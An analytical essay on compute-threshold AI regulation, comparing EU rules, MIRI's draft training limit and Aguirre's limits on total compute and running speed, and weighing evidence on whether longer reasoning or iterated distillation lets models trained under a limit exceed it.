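The European Commission's *General FAQ* also says when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it, which is when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this threshold. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A company could therefore add up to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a 10^25 model before the new duties applied. MIRI's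 draft would ban added training above 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth as much.

A commenter on MIRI's post points out that California's threshold is higher than the EU's and counts fine-tuning toward the total. The commenter expects politicians to balk at MIRI's proposal because it bans models that current laws don't class as frontier systems. The commenter also suspects that lawmakers chose the existing thresholds because they were politically feasible, not because they were safe. The legal thresholds provide useful experience in counting operations, but they aren't evidence that models below 10^25 or 10^26 operations are safe.

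Governments also mostly rely on developers to report the count accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent way to check reported figures or to find undeclared training runs. Developers have little reason to lie just to avoid paperwork, but they would have a much stronger reason if the true figure made their model illegal.

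### What counts towards the total

Even an honest developer may not know which operations to count, such as whether to include those used to generate synthetic data (training material written by an AI). In the EU, developers must count them along with pre-training and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, and generating text with a finished model doesn't adjust them.

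Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP to have an existing model write textbooks and 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train a new model on them. The European method counts both, so the total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over MIRI's limit. The draft's own definition counts only the 8 × 10^23 FLOP of training, so the run can go ahead if the inspectors approve.

Distillation creates a larger discrepancy. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, a developer could distil a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using only 3 × 10^23 FLOP, well within MIRI's limit, though modern models may not compress as well. A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the student's, for a total of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. But the web now contains a lot of chatbot-written text, and under a strict version of that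 rule, almost any new language model's total would include the compute of every chatbot whose text was in its training data.

Developers can also get around a threshold by building a model from parts of others, a method listed in *Beyond Training*. In the simplest kind of merging, a developer averages the weights of several models with the same architecture, which takes almost no computation. Three models trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each would all be legal under MIRI's limit, and averaging them is not a training run. The merged model would probably be weaker than one trained with the combined 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, but it is plainly wrong to count its training compute as zero.

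Adding up the compute of all the parents can also overcount. Suppose the three models are versions of one original that took 9 × 10^23 operations, each fine-tuned with another 10^22. Their separate totals add up to 2.73 × 10^24, which would make the merged model illegal. But that sum counts the original's training three times, and the actual total is 9.3 × 10^23. To avoid this, a regulator would need a record of the training runs behind every model, and developers who build on published models often don't know how much compute went into them.

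These gaps matter more for runs below 10^22 operations, where MIRI's draft requires no approval, than for runs that inspectors attend, because inspectors can refuse a technique that makes the count misleading. The count also covers only training, so it leaves out whatever a user gains by letting the model reason for longer.

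## Keep the Future Human: limits on total compute and on running speed

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes counting the compute a model uses while reasoning as well as the compute used to train it. He believes hard global limits can keep AI's general capability at "approximately human level". The training and reasoning behind any AI output could use no more than 10^27 FLOP in total, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments could adjust both limits. Companies would report every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, at first with quarterly estimates and eventually with a certified count attached to each output.

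The limit on total compute is a thousand times higher than MIRI's training limit, because Aguirre wants it mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He calls compute a "somewhat blunt tool" and doubts that any limit, unless quite low, would prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. He therefore also proposes liability and licensing rules for dangerous systems that stay within the compute limits.

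Governments would enforce the limits through hardware built into the chips. Many phones already contain hardware that blocks unapproved software. An AI chip could similarly stop working unless it received a new licence for each batch of operations, or connect only to chips on an approved list. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so Aguirre thinks enforcement would need only a handful of firms to cooperate.

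### What 10^20 operations per second allows

About 101,000 H100s, running at full speed with 16-bit numbers, would reach the limit. How much work they could do depends on the model. To produce one token, a model performs roughly two operations for each active parameter (each number it uses for that token). A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token:

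10^20 / (2 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^8 tokens per second

Aguirre estimates that 7 tokens per second keeps up with human thought. At that rate, the limit allows about 71 million simultaneous workers, eight times the number of researchers in the world.

| Running speed | H100s at full speed | Tokens per second | Workers at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 1 | 5,000 | 700 |
| Reporting threshold, 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 5 million | 700,000 |
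| Limit, 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | 500 million | 71 million |

These figures are upper bounds because chips rarely run at full speed and processing long documents takes extra operations. At 40% of full speed, the same chips would support about 29 million workers.

Aguirre's own figures imply far fewer workers, but they seem to rest on an estimate of GPT-4's compute per token that is a thousand times too high. He writes that a system needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person, so the limit would allow only 10,000 to 100,000 workers. He starts from 560 trillion operations per token for the original GPT-4. At two operations per parameter, that implies 280 trillion active parameters, and 280 billion is much more plausible. With that correction, the limit allows about 26 million copies of GPT-4 working at human speed.

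Aguirre also calculates that o3 needed about 10^20 FLOP/s to solve ARC-AGI puzzles as fast as a person. If that is right, the limit would allow only one copy of o3 to work at human speed. But a model with 100 billion active parameters would have to generate between 5 and 50 billion tokens per puzzle to use that much compute, so his estimate is probably too high here as well. If he chose the limit with these numbers in mind, it permits far more work than he intended.

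The limit also hardly restricts how fast any one copy runs. A copy of the 100-billion-parameter model running at a hundred times human speed would use 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about one 700,000th of the limit. Developers can also speed up a copy without adding operations to each token. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes a mode that generates tokens up to eight times faster than the standard one.

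The limit does restrict the size of a workforce. The billion fast experts that Kokotajlo imagines under Plan A would need 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP/s, or 1,400 times the limit, if they were copies of this model and counted as one system. But a fixed limit allows more agent work as chips get better at running agents. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold. The same number of operations per second therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

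A government could set a much lower limit, but it could not realistically use one to restrict a system to one person's workload. An AI doing one person's work at human speed needs only a seven-hundredth of an H100, so a limit that low would ban ordinary use of almost every AI chip.

### Whether copies count as one system

The 71 million workers could be one system or 71 million separate ones. To settle which, Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give a rule for tracing compute. An output's total compute includes every digital computation whose result, if different, could have changed the output. That covers the model's reasoning, its training and the preparation of its data. If another AI wrote some of the data, the total includes that AI's training and reasoning too, and so on back to the point where a person made a "significant change to the input". A system's running speed is the increase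 in this total from one output to the next, divided by the time between them.

Suppose a thousand copies of a model answer a thousand unrelated customers. No copy affects another's answers, so each counts as a separate system running far below the limit. If one more copy reads all the answers and writes a summary, that summary draws on the work of all 1,001 copies. Copies therefore count together to the extent that they influence each other, and regulators would assume a connection unless there was a clear reason not to. This rule addresses the worry about a huge coordinated research force, but it would count a million scam bots that never communicated as a million small systems.

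Tracing every influence would be difficult, so Appendix A offers an approximation. For a model that runs steadily, the inspector can use the cluster's total speed. This can give a different answer from the full rule, as two examples show.

| Case | By tracing influence | By cluster speed |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 H100s serving unrelated customers | many small systems, all legal | 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, illegal |
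| Two clusters of 60,000 H100s whose agents email each other | one system at 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, illegal | two systems at 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s each, legal |

A list of approved chip connections can block the very fast links between chips that training a large model requires, but it would not stop agents on the two clusters from coordinating by sending ordinary text over the internet.

The definition of speed also needs a fixed averaging period. Suppose agents on 1,000 H100s work for an hour at 10^18 FLOP/s, performing 3.6 × 10^21 operations. Another copy of the model, which updates its user every ten seconds, then reads their results. Its next update depends on 3.6 × 10^21 more operations than the last one did, so its speed under the definition is 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That is over three times the limit, although the cluster never ran at more than a hundredth of the limit.

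### Counting earlier models

The tracing rule closes several gaps in MIRI's count. It includes the compute used to write synthetic data and to train the teacher model in distillation. It also counts each computation only once, so the total for a model merged from three versions of the same original would include the original's training compute only once.

Compute used for reasoning also counts toward the limit on total compute. A system running at the speed limit performs 10^27 operations in 116 days, so if it worked that long without significant human input, it would reach the total limit even if training it had taken no compute. One copy of the 100-billion-parameter model running at human speed would take over 20 million years to reach that limit, so in practice counting reasoning affects only very large groups of agents.

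A model's total compute is hard to calculate because it is unclear how far back to count. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that companies increasingly use AI systems to build their successors. If an old model writes the training code for a new one, a change in the old model's computations could change the new model's outputs, so the new model's total includes the compute used to train the old model and the models that helped build it.

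Counting the compute of earlier generations adds little at first. If each generation takes five times as much compute as the last, all the earlier ones together add a quarter to the newest model's total (1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 and so on). But under a ceiling, training compute can't keep growing. If every generation took 10^26 operations, the tenth would reach the 10^27 limit and the eleventh would be illegal. The rule would get stricter for AI that keeps improving itself, which suits Aguirre's purpose. However, a developer could restart the count by having a person revise the code or data, and Aguirre doesn't specify how much revision is enough.

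Aguirre's compute total excludes trial models that people judge and discard. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* mentions an estimate that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Much of the compute a company uses to develop a model might therefore not count. The exclusion would no longer apply if an AI chose which trial to keep, but a company could restore it by having an employee sign off on the AI's choice.

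### How the limit compares with training runs in 2026

Aguirre set the limit on total compute above that of any model in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI had released a month earlier, was the first model to use more than 10^26 FLOP. By October 2026, the largest training run had nearly reached the limit. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026), citing a New York Times graphic based on Epoch AI's estimates, puts GPT-6 Astra at almost 10^27 operations.

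| Model | Training compute | Share of the 10^27 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | half |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | almost 10^27 FLOP | nearly all |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10^26 FLOP | less than a tenth |

The Claude figure comes from Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. He said that many of these models took much less than 10^26, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure also includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). In a comment on that post, Vladimir Nesov says he thinks Anthropic's largest models took more than 10^26. He guesses that its next one will take about 1.5 × 10^27, which Aguirre's limit would ban.

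The limit would therefore barely allow OpenAI's best model, while Anthropic could train a model with ten times as much compute as most of its 2026 models used. GPT-6 Astra might already exceed the limit if the estimate covers only its own training, because Aguirre would add the compute of any models that helped to build it. If it is within the limit, then the limit permits a system that can do a working week's worth of software engineering and solve famous problems in mathematics. Aguirre foresaw that better algorithms might soon make the limit too loose, and would let an international agency lower it.

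Companies already have the hardware to exceed the 10^27 FLOP limit. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month. Aguirre puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could reach 10^27 in a little over two months. Lee expects another Microsoft site to do over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to about a week.

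### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre judges AI below superintelligence by three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing tasks well). He thinks the most acute risks come from systems strong in all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so existing rules would still apply to it. A highly capable general model that can't act by itself would also face lighter rules than one that can.

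A company that built or ran a system strong in all three would be strictly liable, meaning victims would not have to prove the company was at fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so victims could hold any company involved responsible for all of the harm. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and judges could order a company to stop training or running a dangerous system. Aguirre hopes these measures would deter companies until regulation was ready, which could take years. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law.

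A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be safe. It could also qualify by staying below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than the limits, or at most 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^19 FLOP/s for running. The compute exemption is too generous because, going by McCandlish's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 could meet the training condition, however autonomous, general and intelligent they were.

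The licensing rules that follow have five tiers.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | weak in all three properties | nothing | nothing |
| 1 | strong in one | nothing | possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | strong in two | registration | an approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | strong in all three | approval of a safety and security plan | a guaranteed bound on the risk of major harm, and a permanent off switch |
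| 4 | above either compute limit | ban | ban |

A chess program is strong only in intelligence, so nobody would need permission to train one. The tiers also don't average strengths and weaknesses, so a developer could not offset a dangerous ability by making the model worse at something else.

### Deciding whether a system is "strong"

Appendix D defines the three properties in words and gives examples, but it sets no tests or pass marks. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if people can easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including some the developer didn't train it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at its best tasks and, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks. An inspector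 would still have to decide how many steps a task must have, how wide the range must be and which experts to compare the system with.

Some of the examples make this harder. Aguirre classes MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That puts it in tier 2, which would require a safety case and independent audits. He classes GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, but his definition includes models that people can easily make autonomous, and elsewhere in the essay he notes that developers can turn language models into agents with wrappers, a simple kind of scaffold.

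The liability and licensing rules also treat uneven abilities differently. For liability, a system is weak if it is below expert level at the tasks "for which it is intended". Licensing depends on the tasks it does best. A model sold for customer service that is mediocre at that job but expert at finding security flaws would be weak under the liability rule and could be strong under the licensing rule. The licensing definition is safer, because a criminal can use an ability whether or not the developer intended the model to have it.

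GPT-6 Astra is easier to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that leads in software engineering, cybersecurity and science, and can install and test software autonomously. It belongs in tier 3 on any natural reading, although OpenAI's lawyers could cite its weak AutomationBench score to argue that its expertise isn't broad enough. But tier 3 requires approval before training, when nobody can yet test the model for the three properties, so the developer would have to predict its tier.

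A system may also move between tiers. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general AI that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Someone with the weights might be able to undo either restriction with further training. To count as passive for liability, a system must remain very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". If regulators apply this test strictly, few highly capable general models will qualify.

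Aguirre also points out that a developer could use half of its allowed compute for general training and half for training in a narrow field. The resulting system would have superhuman skill in that field, backed by near-human general ability. He presents this as a benefit, and it could be one in medicine. Under the 10^27 limit, each half would be 5 × 10^26 operations, as much as Grok 4's entire training. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took only about 2 × 10^20 operations, so the narrow half would be 2.5 million times as large.

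A developer could use the same method to build a model that was superhuman at cyberattacks or AI research. As long as it couldn't act by itself, it would be in tier 2, and the developer would only have to register it before training. Aguirre sees a similar problem with expert virology systems, which he writes should probably be in a higher tier even if they are narrow and passive. That means judging them by the harm their knowledge could do.

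## Inference scaling: the 2026 test of whether longer reasoning defeats a training limit

MIRI's limit counts only training, unlike Aguirre's, so someone could train a model just inside it and then let the model reason for as long as they could afford. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argued in 2025 that this practice, called inference scaling, could undo training limits. In 2026 a fellow at MIRI tested Ord's arguments against public data.

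### Ord's two arguments

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, February 2025) starts from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI had shown that o1 did better on a difficult mathematics benchmark when it used more compute on each question. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Ord compares pre-training to an employee's years at school and university, and inference to the time they get for a piece of work. A language model without extra inference has to write a client's report in one go, but with ten times as much inference it can draft the report, criticise the draft and revise it.

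Ord's first argument is that time on the job can partly replace education. He estimated that ten times as much inference often improves a model as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training, and suggested a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations gets 10,000 times the usual inference, which is four orders of magnitude. Four times 0.7 is 2.8, so it should perform like a model trained with 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26, operations. Ord rounds this to 10^27.

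Users pay for long reasoning on every task, whereas the developer pays for training once. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. In the interview, Ord imagines paying $10,000 an hour for work that might have cost a dollar. Nobody could staff an economy at that price, which eases the worry about billions of copies that Plan A leaves open. The high price does little to prevent misuse, because a group seeking help with a chemical weapon needs to pay for only a few good answers.

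The second argument is about training. A developer can have a model reason at length, then train a new model of the same size to give the improved answers directly. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model, so each round starts from a better model than the last.

In October 2025, Ord softened the wording on compute thresholds in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). In the February version, Ord wrote that inference scaling at deployment would "derail" governance by training compute, and used a heading that referred to "breaking" the strategy. In the October version, Ord wrote that it would "potentially undermine" such measures and "complicate" the strategy. Ord added that governments need not abandon thresholds. Models with large training runs benefit from long reasoning too, so the most capable models will probably still be ones that used a lot of compute.

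That defence works for a filter, which only has to rank models in roughly the right order, but not for a ceiling. A ceiling fails if long reasoning lifts a legal model above the permitted level, even if an illegal model would have been better still.

### How far reasoning can replace training

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson collected evidence on this trade-off in 2023, before reasoning models existed. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of the limits of each technique. The table converts these estimates from orders of magnitude into factors.

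| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 40× | 40× |
| Pruning (removing weights the model can do without) | about 10× | about 10× |
| Trying many times, when answers are expensive to check | 10× | 28× |
| Trying many times, when answers are cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

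As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten, while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Developers can often combine techniques for larger savings.

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute on the vertical axis, the combinations that give the same score form an L-shaped curve. Around the bend, a developer can use less training and more inference, or the reverse. Along either arm, adding more of one no longer reduces how much of the other is needed. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* estimates that the range over which the two can be traded often spans a few orders of magnitude.

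The upright arm matters most for a training limit because it shows the minimum training needed to reach a given score, however long the model reasons. If a dangerous ability needs more training than the limit allows, the limit works even against someone with unlimited chips. If less training is enough, the limit only increases the computing needed to use the ability.

Researchers can also express the value of reasoning as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On three sets of science and mathematics questions, early reasoning models had a gain of about tenfold. If a government had set a training limit based on models from before o1, the limit would soon have been about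 ten times too high in those subjects. Adding the ability to reason at length can also take very little extra training, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

### Ruiloba Portilla's analysis

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the trade-off in published test results. MIRI, which has a stake in the answer, hosted the fellowship for this work, though the conclusions are Ruiloba Portilla's own. The scores and token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and most of the training figures were Epoch AI's estimates. The main analysis used four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (questions from experts in many fields) and a test of reasoning about long documents.

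For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then did the same for groups of models with similar training compute, and for models released in the same half-year.

In every half-year period, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off or fell. Models with more training scored higher at any given reasoning budget. Newer models also got more out of the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks their best run used more tokens than the best run of earlier periods. The rate at which extra tokens raised scores showed no consistent trend. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a model's training still bounds what long reasoning can achieve, so training limits remain useful.

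OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, released on the same day, allow a closer comparison. The smaller model took 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train and the larger one nine times as many, so MIRI's limit falls between them. The larger model scored higher at every reasoning budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. In general, the larger model gained more from extra reasoning on the harder benchmarks.

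The ratios are rough because Ruiloba Portilla calculated each slope from two levels of reasoning effort. But if the pattern holds, the legal model would fall further behind the illegal one on hard tasks as both reasoned for longer, which is what a supporter of the limit would want.

The evidence for a plateau is weaker. Each token band contains different models, so the levelling-off doesn't show that any one model would stop improving if it had more time. Some of the models that use the most tokens may just be inefficient. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so they would level off near the top even if a model were still getting more capable. The analysis leaves out repeated attempts with a check on the answers, the technique that saves the most training in Villalobos and Atkinson's table. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges this gap, the shortage of data and the uncertainty in the training figures.

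### A factor of 14, not 25

Ruiloba Portilla illustrates the trade-off with a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 operations reach it with 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 need 1.6 million. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is about 14, which is 1.16 orders. A difference of 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25, or about 2.8 million tokens. The error may have come from reading 14 as 1.4 times ten.

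The corrected figure still fits Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate of one to two orders of magnitude, but it means that reasoning replaces more training than the post suggests. Using the post's figure, each order of magnitude of reasoning replaces 0.71 orders of training, almost exactly Ord's 0.7. The correction raises that to 0.86.

Even the factor of 14 may overstate the extra compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under the usual recipe for efficient training, which Ord describes in an appendix, a model trained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so 14 times as many tokens from the smaller model would take only about 4.5 times as much compute. Actual models don't always follow the recipe. The larger gpt-oss model uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token as the smaller one, and at that ratio 14 times as many tokens would take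 about ten times as much compute.

The token counts appear to be totals for the whole benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.6 million tokens is at most about 8,000 per question, or roughly 6,000 words of reasoning. The comparison therefore covers fairly short reasoning, and someone trying to get around a training limit could run the model for much longer.

### Budgets of millions of tokens

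The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, has tried far larger budgets. Its study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt at a task. When the text became too long for a model to handle, software replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Because each model kept working on the same task, this is a better test of whether longer reasoning helps than a comparison between different models.

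The table shows the average gain on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity from raising the budget above its usual level. Where the usual budget is a range, the table uses the upper end.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's budget (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
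| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the largest budget, as were all ten models on a set of cybersecurity challenges. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual budget. The plateau evidently varies by task, so a limit that holds for medical advice might not hold for hacking.

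Most users would see smaller gains than the experiment found, for two reasons. AISI counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, and in half the runs the model received automated feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Such feedback is unrealistic for most questions, though some dangerous tasks do provide it, since an attacker can easily see whether a stolen password works. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain because AISI used only 12 problems.

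Newer models plateaued later. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while their successors mostly kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues don't separate the effect of more training compute from that of better methods. If better methods are responsible, a model within a fixed training limit could also learn to use longer reasoning.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of model size. It gave four Qwen3.5 models 50 million tokens each to work on a packing puzzle. The largest led at every budget, as Ruiloba Portilla would predict, but it levelled off earlier than the smaller ones. It led because it started better, not because it gained faster from extra tokens. This is one puzzle, and different companies ran the models, but the result gives a reason not to assume that small models always stop improving first.

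A test can also create a false plateau if it stops agents too soon. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises steeply with the time a person needs for the same task, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. With a budget of 10 million tokens, every model would fail the week-long tasks, whatever its ability.

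However, using a billion tokens on a week's work is not necessarily a substitute for training. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks* points out that people also need longer for bigger jobs, and proposes comparing the AI's cost with the cost of a person doing the same work. If both costs double, the AI is just doing a larger job. If only the AI's cost rises, the user is paying for more inference to get better performance on the same job. Only this second kind of spending lets a weakly trained model catch up with a strongly trained one.

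### Very long reasoning on research mathematics

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is the most striking case of long reasoning so far. It showed that the equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without bound, even when the motion starts smoothly. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof took 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens, and the group that found it had about 10,000 agents. That token count is over a thousand times the largest budget AISI gave a single attempt.

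This is hard to reconcile with a general plateau at a few thousand or even a few million tokens. A computer can check a proof, so failed attempts do no harm. But the proof is poor evidence that long reasoning defeats a training limit, because OpenAI describes the model as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI was still training the model and gave the agents a newer version partway through. Staff also moved agents onto the problem after a related success and passed useful ideas between groups. Nobody has reported a comparable result from a model trained with 10^24 operations.

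Most of the model's other results needed much less. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from October, puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. That average excludes attempts that produced no result. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and arranged its results in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each problem took three hours, the total was about 32 hours per group. This is still modest and suggests that the model's training contributed more than extreme amounts of reasoning did.

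The Navier–Stokes effort also shows that long reasoning adds little to a compute total that includes inference, as Aguirre's does. If the model had 100 billion active parameters, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, not counting the processing of the text the agents read. That is less than 3% of what MIRI would allow for training one model.

### How much lower the limit would have to be

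Suppose a government is willing to allow systems as capable as a model trained with 10^24 operations that reasons for an ordinary length of time, but no more. It would have to set the training limit lower than 10^24 to leave room for longer reasoning. The size of this margin depends on how much extra reasoning is useful and how much training it replaces:

margin = (useful increase in reasoning)^k

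Here k is the number of orders of magnitude of training compute that one order of magnitude of reasoning compute replaces. It is 0.5 in Villalobos and Atkinson's table for repeated attempts when checking takes little compute, 0.7 by Ord's rule, and 0.86 by Ruiloba Portilla's corrected figures.

| Useful increase in reasoning | k = 0.5 | k = 0.7 | k = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3× | 5× | 7× |
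| 100× | 10× | 25× | about 50× |
| 10,000× | 100× | 630× | about 2,800× |

The last figure is an extrapolation, since the 0.86 comes from models whose training compute differed by only a factor of ten. A margin of 10 to 50 times seems reasonable for general use, which would put the limit between 2 × 10^22 and 10^23 operations. For tasks whose answers are easy to check, the techniques in the table can reduce the training compute needed by up to a factor of 1,000, so the limit would have to be 10^21. Scher and colleagues calculate that the 16 H100s MIRI would leave unmonitored can perform 10^22 operations in about a week. The same chips could perform 10^21 in less than a day, so inspectors could not enforce a limit that low.

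A government needs a smaller margin if it has already seen similar models reason at length. MIRI compared its limit with DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, both reasoning models, so what people know about their abilities already reflects some inference scaling. The margin then only has to cover reasoning beyond what testers have tried. This is a good reason for testers to report ability at a range of budgets instead of a single one, as McFadyen and colleagues advise.

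Cost is a weak safeguard for the remaining gap. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined set of benchmarks, falls by a median factor of 73 each year. A weighted average gives a factor of 32,000, mostly because o1 was so expensive, but leaving out the score level that o1 distorts brings that average down to 27. Reasoning that costs $1,000 today would cost $37 in a year if costs fell by a factor of 27, and $14 if they fell by a factor of 73. Part of the fall comes from improvements in models and chips, which an agreement like MIRI's would slow.

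Regulators could instead try to limit reasoning itself. Ord objects that this would mean regulating how people use a model, which is harder than regulating the model. *Beyond Training* finds that no current compute threshold attaches a duty to inference, although Ord notes that the EU's code of practice requires developers to take inference into account. He suggests a threshold that would cover any model pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any pre-trained with more than about 10^24 that has also had post-training for long reasoning. He concedes that this would make the threshold less clear-cut.

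### Training on the results of long reasoning

A training limit is harder to defend against Ord's second argument, because the next model can still improve after one model's reasoning plateaus. The argument relies on a method called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification improves a model by giving it more inference, and distillation trains a model to produce the better answers without the extra inference.

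DeepMind used this loop for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017. It started with an untrained network that estimated which moves were good and who was winning. A search program used these estimates to look many moves ahead, running the network thousands of times per move, and so played better than the network alone. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network then guided the next round of searches.

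AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 after 40 days and 29 million games, which implies about 1,160 rounds. The best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network still had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional. Training had moved much of the benefit of long calculation into the network, so a limit on inference would not have held the network back. The loop eventually stopped improving, but far above human level.

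The method may not work as well for language models, because essays and business plans don't have an exact score as Go does. Ord lists other ways it could fail, such as an early plateau or a need for larger and larger models. He wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a company use it successfully for language models. He also thinks it might work only in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. That would make the system's abilities even more uneven, superhuman in a few fields and ordinary in the rest.

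MIRI's ban on post-training above 10^23 operations would prohibit a large version of the loop. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, it allows training on about 170 billion tokens. Someone could train such a model on every token from the Navier–Stokes effort and stay within the limit. If the training were split into as many rounds as AlphaGo Zero needed, each round could use about 140 million tokens. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to improve a language model in every round.

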